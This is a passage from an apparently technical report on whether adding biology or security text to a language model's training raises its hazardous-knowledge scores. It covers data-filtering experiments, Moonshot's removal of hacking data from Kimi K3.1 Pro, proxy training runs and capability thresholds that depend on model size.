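The same team tested how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge, which is closer to the question a developer faces before adding data. They fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as related to biological threats, a total of 305 million tokens. These papers include the sources of the test questions, so they are about as relevant to the test as added data could be.

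Training on the test's own source papers raised the filtered models' scores, but they stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The weak filter had caused a nine-point gap on the hard-to-guess questions, and this training did not close it.

However, the strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents from pretraining. If they were of average length, they contained some 42 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning added back less than 1% of that amount. The fine-tuning also came after the main training and used one fifteenth of pretraining's highest learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good data. The developer in the invented example plans to add 20 billion tokens of life science, more than 60 times as much text, although far less of it would be about dangerous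 viruses.

This result need not conflict with the DETER experiment, in which a filtered model caught up on medical text after only 100,000 tokens. DETER measured loss, which can fall without the model learning many facts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out that a model's loss on scientific papers partly reflects how well it has learned their section headings, citation patterns and formatting. The paper's general training data therefore includes ordinary papers in the same format, so any further improvement on hazardous papers should come from learning their content.

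O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers, and the filtered models' hazardous scores didn't change. Other models had learned the biology in pretraining and then gone through circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning these models on the same Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression.

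Both kinds of model scored low on the hazard test before the articles were added, and a hazard classifier would probably have flagged very little of the new text. A forecaster who looked only at the test scores and the data would have predicted the same result for both. A correct forecast also required knowing why the starting scores were low.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried a similar removal on a much larger model before publishing its weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, announced in October 2026, as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. This included a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

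Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model got better at attacking software as post-training grew. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot's own hacking test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model gets the program, a short hint and three attempts to produce a working attack. A version trained with the flagged data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

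The score therefore rose by 57 points between Kimi K3 and the unfiltered version. Moonshot held the security data responsible for the improvement, but removing that data lowered the score by less than ten points. A drop near the top of a percentage scale looks smaller than it is, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, though most of the improvement still remained.

A rise or fall of this size can still determine whether a model crosses a threshold. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of what any model could do in cyberattacks. By the company's count, the removal moved the model from above to below a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%, but the change was far too small to support a claim that the model is incapable of dangerous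 cyberattacks.

The released and unfiltered versions allow a comparison with and without the flagged data, which developers of large models rarely publish. The comparison with Kimi K3 is less informative, because post-training changed in many ways at once. Maier notes that the announcement also gives no details of training data or compute. Without knowing how much data was removed, nobody can calculate how many points a given amount of security text added.

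### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, which may explain why filtering works better on biology than on hacking. For example, one of the public WMDP questions asks which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus experiment. A model that wasn't trained on text about the experiment can't easily work out the answer from general genetics.

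They contrast this with toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. Other teams had filtered harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those teams and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

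Hacking needs both knowledge and skill. To attack a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, run it, interpret the error and try again. Fixing an ordinary bug takes most of the same steps, so a model could learn them from general coding tasks without any text about security. The material a filter can recognise, such as descriptions of known flaws, may supply only the remaining part of the ability.

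The Kimi result fits this explanation, but others are possible. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security in pretraining, and more coding practice may have taught it to use that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed flagged biology from the start of training, which makes their experiment a much stronger test of what a model can do without the material. Moonshot's filter may also have missed a lot of security text. Some of the contrast between biology and hacking may come from the tests themselves, because a multiple-choice test of facts differs from a test of practical work.

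To separate these explanations, someone could train a coding model from scratch without security text, then test it on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and a set of practical attack tasks. If the skill argument is correct, the score on the questions should fall much further than the score on the tasks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and gives offensive hacking and defensive security as its example.

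Until someone runs such an experiment, a count of flagged tokens is better evidence about a model's score on a test of specialist facts than about its score on a test of hacking. If a developer adds a large amount of ordinary code, the hacking score may change even if the count is low.

### Why an addition is not a removal in reverse

Suppose that flagged text turns out to be worth nine points in a filtering experiment. It is tempting to conclude that adding a similar amount of similar text would raise a score by nine points. Let s(D) be the average score after training on data D, F the flagged documents within D, and A a planned addition. The two effects are

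removal effect = s(D) − s(D without F)

addition effect = s(D with A) − s(D)

The filtering experiment measures the effect of removing flagged text, but the developer wants to know the effect of adding more. Even if the added data (A) and the flagged data (F) contain the same kind and amount of text, the two effects have different baselines. The removal effect compares training on some flagged text with training on none, while the addition effect compares training on more with training on some.

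A hypothetical model scores 34% with no virology papers in its training data, 43% with a billion tokens of them, and 46% with two billion. Removing the first billion lowers the score by nine points, but adding a second billion raises it by only three. When each addition has less effect than the last, a removal experiment exaggerates the effect of adding more papers to an unfiltered model. It would be a better guide for a developer whose model starts with no such papers. In the image-generator experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, the first flagged images likewise raised the rate of unsafe outputs much more than later ones did.

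Redundancy can hide the effect of a flagged paper. If a fact appears both in the paper and in a lecture that the filter missed, removing the paper may not change the score, because the model can still learn the fact from the lecture. The researchers would then record the paper as harmless, even though it could raise the score of a model that had seen neither source.

Duplicated information of this kind is probably common. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites findings that undesired text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. Duplication could also partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored nine or ten points above chance on the hard-to-guess questions.

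A model may also learn more from some documents together than from each alone. For example, it may need basic biology before it can learn much from a paper on technique. Adding the missing documents could then raise the score by more than any removal experiment suggested.

The order of training also matters. A filter that runs from the start removes text throughout training, while new data is usually added late. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on material may work less well than including that material in pretraining. This would help explain why 305 million tokens of biology papers did not fully restore the missing knowledge. But continued pretraining can use far more tokens and a higher learning rate than fine-tuning, so late additions may not always have weak effects.

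The remaining difference is the replacement text. O'Brien and colleagues put more cleared science into their weak-filter run, while the added biology in the invented example would displace general text and code. Replacement text can also unexpectedly raise scores on hazardous knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on documents, even those with deliberately false biology often raised these scores.

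These problems don't all bias the results in the same direction, so no simple correction turns a removal result into a forecast of what adding data would do. A removal experiment can show that a type of text contributed to a score under one set of conditions, but finding no effect doesn't show that the text is safe to add to a different model.

### The missing experiments with measured doses

The direct solution is to add hazard-related text in several known amounts and measure the score after each. Published experiments of this kind on language models are hard to find. The closest from 2026 may be *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which trained models of 800 million parameters on 99% general text and 1% text split equally among four dual-use domains. Its purpose was to store each domain in a separate part of the model so that a developer could control access to it. The share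 of dual-use text stayed at 1%, so the results can't show whether doubling it would double the effect.

The models in *Beyond Data Filtering* were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the paper measured loss instead, using Spanish text and Wikipedia's biology articles as harmless stand-ins. Larger models cost much more to train. The contract for computing time that covered all of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs was worth $476,000, and each additional dose would need another run.

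Testing an addition in the late stage would take less compute, because the runs could share a starting point. O'Brien and colleagues have published the strong-filter model as it stood after the first 500 billion tokens. Another team could continue training from that checkpoint on late-stage mixtures with different amounts of biology, using only 50 billion tokens per run. The results would show how a filtered model's score rises with the amount of biology, and whether the rise slows down.

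Such a study would also help answer wider questions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless data that has passed a filter, how much data this would take, and how the answer changes with scale. An experiment could vary the amounts of ordinary biology and flagged virology separately. If ordinary biology alone raised the virology score, the developer in the invented example would have to treat all 20 billion tokens as a possible cause, including the great majority that no classifier had flagged.

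## Can small training runs show which scores will move?

Filtering experiments cover other developers' models and data, but a developer can test the data it plans to add to its own model with proxy runs, which are training runs at a fraction of the full size. AI companies routinely choose pretraining data this way. Nearly all the evidence on the accuracy of proxy runs comes from ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and most of it concerns choosing between corpora rather than forecasting a score.

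### The procedure

The developer first picks a model size and a number of tokens small enough for repeated training runs. It then prepares two data mixtures. In the invented case, one contains 10% life-science text, and the other replaces that text with general text and code. The model design, number of tokens and learning rate are the same for both. The developer trains on each mixture several times with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and any random starting parameters. It tests every model, then subtracts the average score of the models trained without the life-science text from the average score of those trained with it.

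In the last step, the developer uses this result to predict how the target run's score will change. The developer can assume that the score will change by the same amount, or only in the same direction. The developer can also repeat the experiment at several sizes, fit a formula to the results, and extrapolate to the target run.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines an equivalent of the score change for a complete training recipe, which includes the model's size. A proxy run measures the change for a smaller-scale recipe. They stress that proxy runs alone can't show whether the change is the same for the full-size recipe. Checking this requires training larger models.

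The developer can make the run smaller by training small models from scratch, or by copying the real checkpoint and training the copies for a short time, which produces trial branches. A small model starts from random parameters, so it may learn a lot from biology that the real model has already learned. A branch starts with the real model's size and knowledge, and differs from the target run only in the length of training.

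Branches therefore fit continued pretraining better. König and colleagues warn that training a checkpoint further can be a misleading substitute for pretraining from scratch. A developer that already plans to train the checkpoint further mostly avoids this problem, provided the branch uses the same kind of training as the planned run. For example, fine-tuning on several passes through the data would be a poor substitute for continued pretraining. Privacy researchers who fine-tuned models this way overestimated how much private text models leak, because models memorise repeated text and tend to forget text they saw once, early in pretraining.

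### Ranking 25 corpora with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of small models trained from scratch. The team trained 1,050 models, using three random seeds for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They stopped the runs for the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest. The corpora included well-known web collections, versions with a source such as code or Reddit removed, and versions with stricter quality filters.

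The team then measured how often a small model picked the better of two corpora for the 1-billion-parameter model. Let y_A and y_B be the large model's scores after training on corpora A and B, averaged over the three seeds, and let ŷ_A and ŷ_B be the small model's scores. Over the set P of all pairs,

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

The bracket counts as 1 if both models put the pair in the same order and 0 if they don't. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of pairs correctly by average score on ten multiple-choice tests, or about 240 of the 300 pairs among 25 corpora. Each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one, because every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter and compute grows with parameters times tokens.

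The compute needed for useful rankings varied widely by test. On ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, proxy runs gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, they needed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, only checkpoints from partway through the target runs predicted the ranking better than trivial guessing.

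Magnusson and colleagues traced part of this to noise. Proxy runs can order two corpora only if the difference between their scores is larger than the random variation between runs. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached two points of accuracy for some corpora. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with a signal-to-noise ratio. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, each divided by the average score. Across tests, the correlation between this ratio and decision accuracy was 0.79. A developer can calculate the ratio from its proxy runs before relying on them, and can reduce the noise by averaging scores over several late checkpoints.

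### Using answer probabilities

Accuracy leaves out much of the information in a small model's output. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to the correct answer to a virology question and 40% to a wrong one. If new data raises the correct answer to 25% but the wrong answer remains more likely, the model has learned something, yet its accuracy doesn't change. Averaging the probability of the correct answer over all questions would detect the improvement.

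With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better corpus in more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the target's compute. The small models were so bad at programming that their accuracy gave almost no information about which corpus was better. On two mathematics tests, predictions were close to guessing whether they used these measures or accuracy. When the proxy runs approached the size of the target, accuracy tended to predict better.

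This matters for WMDP because small models know so little virology. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, got only about half the questions right. A model with 150 million parameters would probably score close to chance with or without the added biology data, so a developer that looked only at accuracy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the data had no effect. The probability the model assigns to the correct answer might still rise.

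None of the ten tests in DataDecide measures hazardous knowledge. The models are public, so anyone could run WMDP on them without further training. That would show whether small models can be used to rank general web corpora by their effect on WMDP scores. It wouldn't show how well small models predict the effect of a 10% share of biology data, because the 25 corpora differ mainly in source and quality filtering.

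### Rankings that flip with the learning rate

The DataDecide models of each size used the same standard training settings for every corpus. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues object that when companies train large models, one team usually picks the data using fixed settings, and another then tunes the settings to suit that data. The corpus that produces the best model under the fixed settings may not do so after tuning.

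They found that a small change in learning rate was enough to reverse which dataset gave the better model. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a filtered web corpus called DCLM and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. At one common learning rate, DCLM gave the better model in loss and on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the other version did better on both.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Let ∇ℓ be the gradient of the training loss, which shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes. One training step moves the parameters against the gradient by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. The loss on some separate test text, ℓ_val, then changes by about

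Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

The first term measures alignment, which is how much a step that helps with the training text also helps with the test text. The second term depends on curvature (H), which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A large step along a strongly curved path can overshoot and lose some of the gain. Because the second term contains the square of the learning rate (η), it is negligible when the rate is tiny and grows faster than the first term as the rate rises.

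Changing only the learning rate can reverse which of two corpora looks better. In an invented example, corpus A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature value of 40, and corpus B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature value of 10. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the test loss by 0.00098 and B by 0.00080, so A looks better. At 0.02, A lowers it by 0.012 and B by 0.014, so B looks better.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that alignment decides the ranking. They tested this on 23 data recipes, tuning the settings of the large models separately for each recipe. They compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For three kinds of small model, the correlation between their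 rankings and a larger model's rose from below 0.75 with standard learning rates to above 0.92 with low ones. In a separate comparison between a 125-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model, the low rate brought the correlation above 0.95.

Those figures are for loss on a broad collection of text. The low rate also improved rankings on nearly all the individual text domains and benchmarks. However, the largest target models had only 1 billion parameters, and every run passed through its data once, so the experiments did not test what happens when a developer repeats its biology papers several times.

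A very low learning rate also makes the small model learn much less than it otherwise would, so its scores are a poor guide to how many points the large model would gain. The method is designed to find which corpus has the most potential under ideal settings, but an inability claim depends on the score that the planned settings will produce. A developer that has already chosen those settings can avoid some of the problem by using them in a trial branch.

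### Hundreds of settings at each size

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also blame training settings for the poor reputation of small runs, but they propose searching for good settings. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a curve relating loss to size and data, and tested it on models of up to 268 million. They could not find a usable curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. Trying 64 produced an imprecise curve, and only the curve from 256 accurately predicted the larger models' loss.

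Small models need this much searching because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit of loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search takes little compute because the models are so small. If data grows in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

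Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes when the training data changes, so running hundreds of tiny models with and without the biology may not be enough for the invented developer. They explicitly limit their method to changes in the model, such as its internal design, with the data held fixed. Under that condition, models with the same loss have about the same capabilities, so a researcher can measure loss and ignore the individual tests. This no longer holds when the data changes. Adding biology could improve a model's predictions of scientific text and worsen its predictions of code, leaving its average loss unchanged while its virology score rises.

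That conclusion is compatible with the 80% in DataDecide, which ranked corpora by the small models' results on the tests themselves and not by general loss. But it means the developer can't tune its proxy runs until their general loss is predictable and then use that loss to forecast the virology score. It has to measure something closely connected to virology.

### Scoring worked solutions

Newer methods try to get a better measurement from the same small models, mostly for reasoning, where small models fail so often that their scores can be misleading. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems trended downwards during training, while larger models trained on the same data steadily improved.

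Their method, rBridge, doesn't ask the small model to solve anything. A much stronger model writes out a solution, and the researchers measure how well the small model predicts each token of it. For token i, the score is

−log p_small(i) × w(i)

where p_small(i) is the probability the small model gave to the token. The weight w(i) comes from the strong model's own confidence in that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weighting is meant to emphasise the steps that matter for the solution over numbering and line breaks. A lower total means that the small model follows the reasoning better, even if it could never have produced it.

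On the DataDecide corpora, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with models of under 100 million parameters, averaged over two of the ten tests. The best older measure needed at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Koh and colleagues also came closer than most to forecasting actual scores. From rBridge results at 1 billion parameters, they predicted the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion to within about 1.3 to 1.5 points on average. However, those models were all trained on the same data mixture, and their data differed only in amount. The team then applied a curve fitted on one dataset to another without refitting it, going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and reported a low error. This is the kind of test a data forecast needs, but they had the resources for only one additional dataset.

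In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used measures that don't require the strong model's probabilities, so human experts can write the solutions. They combined ten ways of scoring a token with eight ways of weighting it, which gave 80 measures. The best measure for ranking corpora was how often the solution's next token was among the small model's five most probable, with more weight on common tokens. It ordered more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by the small models' test scores took over 10% of the target's compute to match that accuracy.

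The 85% is probably somewhat higher than a forecaster would achieve, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 measures after seeing how each performed on these corpora. A forecaster would have to choose a measure beforehand, and Patel and colleagues report that no single one was best everywhere. They also have not tested the choice of data for difficult reasoning tasks, because no public collection of models allows it.

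To use either method for virology, the developer would need expert explanations of the answers to hazardous questions, and would have to protect those explanations as sensitive documents. Questions that ask for a single fact may require little reasoning, so the probability the model assigns to the correct answer may work about as well as either method.

### Short branches from the real checkpoint

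Developers of large models already use trial branches to choose late-stage data. Meta tested datasets for its Llama 3 models by training a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters on 40 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly published family of models, describes a smaller version called a microanneal. The team mixes 5 billion tokens of the candidate data with 5 billion tokens of web text, trains a branch on the mixture, and compares that branch with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In one trial, multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score by three points over the web-only branch.

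Not every trial had a matching web-only branch. The team reports the mathematics results as gains over the checkpoint before the trial. By this measure, one dataset added 38.2 points on a test of school mathematics, but that figure includes whatever the model would have gained from any further training at a falling learning rate. Without a score for the same training minus the dataset, the gain doesn't show how much the dataset itself changed the result.

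The length of the branch also makes a large difference. A branch with 5 billion tokens of a synthetic code dataset gained 5.0 points on a programming test over the earlier checkpoint, and one with 12.5 billion tokens gained 13.5 points. The Olmo team therefore follows promising short trials with full 100-billion-token runs on the combined mixture.

In the experiment most like the invented case, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on a mix of 10% medical text and 90% ordinary training data (*Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*). They did runs of six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, and compared each with an equally long run without the extra medical text by subtracting the second result from the first.

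One study compared web pages that a classifier had selected as good medical text with web pages that a language model had rewritten in other styles. The rewritten text was more useful in short training branches, but the selected pages were more useful in long ones, probably because the rewritten text was less varied and the model soon ran out of new things to learn from it. A developer that ran only short branches would have picked the wrong source for a long run. Most of these results come from single runs, so the exact point at which the selected pages became more useful is uncertain.

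Ostapenko and colleagues also found that a branch can give a false alarm. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, with MMLU-style questions added, greatly improved the model's results on medical multiple-choice questions. It had no visible effect when they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. The model had apparently learned the multiple-choice format rather than any medicine. A developer that tests its branches on WMDP should use both question formats to distinguish familiarity with the format from new knowledge of virology.

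The trial should also contain the planned share of new data. A half-and-half microanneal contains five times the planned share of biology. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo models, found that mathematics data helped even when it made up only 10% of a trial mixture, so a realistic share can still produce a measurable effect. *KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training data, is a good template for testing several shares. It trained five independent branches from the same 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, each for 12 billion tokens with identical settings, and varied only how much of one dataset it replaced with the other. Using the same design with ordinary biology and general text would provide part of the missing evidence about how the effect changes with the share of biology.

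The idea that branches predict better than separate small models is less well tested. Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always Learning, Always Mixing* that a separate small model learns differently from the one it stands in for, and that published models often come without a matching small version. Their method trains a small set of extra parameters on top of the current model for each data source, then blends these sets to imitate training on different mixtures. In pretraining experiments with models of 150 to 530 million parameters, its mixtures gave 5–6% lower perplexity, a measure based on loss, than those from a method that used separate small models. The two methods differ in other ways too, and the models were far smaller than those that raise safety concerns.

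### Choosing a corpus and forecasting a score

Proxy runs can rank data mixtures correctly even when they get every score wrong. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 96 models on 50 billion tokens each, with different mixtures of general, code and mathematics data, and compared them with shorter proxy runs.

| Tokens per trial run | Rank correlation, general tests | Rank correlation, code | Rank correlation, mathematics | Trial's mathematics score as a share of the long run's |
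|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 63% |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 69% |
| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 74% |

Trials with 12 billion tokens ranked the mixtures almost perfectly by mathematics score, but the scores themselves were still only about three quarters of those from the long runs. The trials ranked the mixtures poorly on general tests, probably because the mixture hardly affects those scores. Even the shortest trials reached 98% of the long runs' general scores. Virology scores may behave more like mathematics scores, since a model can learn virology only from specialised text.

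*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a proxy that takes less compute. The team trained separate branches on mathematics and code, then averaged their parameters in different proportions to imitate training on a mixture. Ranking the mixtures by the averaged models' scores gave nearly the same order as real training, with a correlation above 0.9, but the scores were consistently offset from the real ones.

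A constant offset doesn't change the order of two corpora, so it doesn't matter to a developer choosing between them. But an inability claim depends on how much the score rises, and decision accuracy doesn't measure errors in that amount. Comparing mixtures with and without the biology data is also a ranking, and most people would guess the order correctly without training anything.

To forecast the score itself, the invented developer could run three pairs of branches, lasting 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, with 10% biology in one branch of each pair and none in the other. The six branches would use 70 billion tokens, or 35% of the compute for the planned run. Suppose the biology raises the virology score by one point in the shortest pair, two in the next and three in the longest, so each doubling of length adds one point to the gain. Going from 20 to 200 billion tokens takes another 3.3 doublings.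 If the trend continued, the full run would raise the score by 6.3 points, from 40% to 46.3%.

If repeated branches differ by a standard deviation of one point, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the score will reach the developer's 50% threshold. The forecast would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, because small errors in the slope grow over the long extrapolation. This calculation assumes that the gain per doubling is constant, which it may not be, since some abilities appear abruptly after more training. Running every branch four times would halve the standard error, but it would take 280 billion tokens, more than the planned run. Recording answer probabilities and averaging the last few checkpoints would reduce the noise with almost no extra training, though the developer would then have to convert the probabilities back into a test score.

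## When does a small model miss what a large one would learn?

A proxy run gives the most serious false reassurance when the added data has no effect on the small model but would teach the full-size one a lot. The developer would wrongly forecast no change in the full-size model's score. Repeating the run wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the small model would again learn nothing.

### Invented biographies in web text

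Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, showed this with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a date and city of birth, a university, a degree subject and an employer, all chosen at random, so a model that hasn't learned them from the biographies can only guess and scores about 0.4%. The team trained models from scratch on a mix of these biographies and educational web pages, repeating the biographies many times with varied wording.

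In one experiment, Gu and colleagues fixed the biographies' share of the training tokens and varied the model's size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The smallest models recalled almost nothing, but above a critical size, accuracy climbed quickly past 60%. They call this a phase transition, the physicists' term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. Raising the biographies' share lowered the critical size.

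They found a similar jump when they fixed the size and varied the share. These are the averages of three runs for a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies:

| Biographies' share of training tokens | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

More training didn't help at low shares. At a 20% share, the team trained the same model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount. It trained on each biography about 3,000 times but still recalled almost none of the facts. The general pattern also held across the batch sizes and learning rates they tried.

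Measuring answer probabilities instead of accuracy may not help here, because Gu and colleagues found the same abrupt change in loss.

Two simple reasoning tasks also had thresholds. In one, the model had to find the largest of 30 numbers. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 of the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so it must have learned a procedure. These thresholds suggest that practical skills could have them too, although hacking is far more complicated than finding the largest number.

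### Why a model with spare capacity learns nothing

The 70-million-parameter model had more than enough capacity to store the biographies. The five facts about each person amount to about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which trained models stored about two bits per parameter, which would be 140 million bits for this model.

Their explanation is that the biographies compete with the web text for this capacity. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so in the theory a fully trained model uses each bit of capacity where it lowers that loss most, much as someone packing a knapsack chooses the items worth most per kilogram. Web text offers a nearly endless supply of patterns, from basic grammar to obscure facts. A small model uses all its capacity on web patterns that lower the loss more per bit than a biography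 would. A large model has capacity left after learning those patterns, and it learns biographies because they lower the loss more per bit than the next web patterns would.

Comparing the two values gives the threshold. Let r be the biographies' share of the mixture, p the frequency of any one fact within the biographies, and M the model's capacity in bits. Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the loss on the biographies by p and the loss on the mixture by rp.

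For the web text, Gu and colleagues assume that loss falls with capacity as a power law:

L_web(M) = C + A·M^(−α)

C is the loss that would remain with unlimited capacity, and A and α are constants fitted to real training runs. One more bit of capacity lowers this loss by αA·M^(−α−1), and the mixture's loss by (1 − r) times as much. The biographies are therefore worth learning only if

rp > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1)

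When the share is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the critical share is

r_crit ≈ αA / (p·M^(α+1))

The right-hand side of the inequality shrinks as the model grows, while the value of a bit about the biographies stays the same until the model has learned them all. The model therefore goes from learning none of the biographies to learning all of them over a fairly narrow range of sizes. The same reasoning applies to a single fact. For the model to learn it, its frequency in the whole mixture, rp, has to exceed a critical frequency that is also proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

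Under the formula, spreading the same share of the training data over twice as many facts halves p and doubles the critical share, so a model can learn more if the developer removes some of the facts. Gu and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter model, with biographies making up 20% of its training data. The model recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they discarded half of the biographies and repeated the others more often, it recalled 37% of the facts in the remaining ones.

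Adding short summaries can have a similar effect. The team supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with compact entries giving only the name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share constant. Entries amounting to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Two additions with the same number of flagged tokens could therefore have very different effects, depending on how often each fact recurs. For example, a model could learn more from a review article that restates known virology than the article's length suggests.

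The theory assumes that the two kinds of text share no information, but virology and general biology do. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), which also treats training as an allocation of capacity, assumes that subjects share basic knowledge and differ more in their rare, specialised topics. If so, the theory's assumption is more reasonable for the specialised facts in WMDP than for the background a model needs to understand them.

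*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that small models also fail because they overwrite what they learn. In experiments with simple artificial tasks, the researchers repeatedly withheld a rare task for a long stretch of training, then briefly reintroduced it. Small models learned a little each time and lost it when training on the common tasks resumed. Larger models kept most of what they had learned and built on it the next time. The team also inserted new tasks at controlled frequencies into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the rare, complex tasks. This makes it less likely that the threshold is specific to made-up biographies.

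### How far the threshold moves between a proxy and its target

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. For each model size, they found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. This critical frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. A separate fit to the loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, for which the theory predicts an exponent of 1.283.

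Suppose the invented developer's model has 7 billion parameters, and a tenth of the added biology data is detailed virology, which makes up 1% of the whole mixture. The developer trains proxies with 70 million parameters, but doesn't know that a model of that size starts to learn the virology facts only when their share reaches 4%. At the planned 1%, the proxies' virology scores don't change.

The target model is 100 times larger, and 100^1.152 is about 200. Its critical share is therefore 4% divided by 200, or 0.02%. The planned share is a quarter of the proxy's critical share and 50 times the target's. With the theoretical exponent, the target's critical share would be about 0.011%. The developer would have needed a proxy with at least 230 million parameters to see any effect at the planned share.

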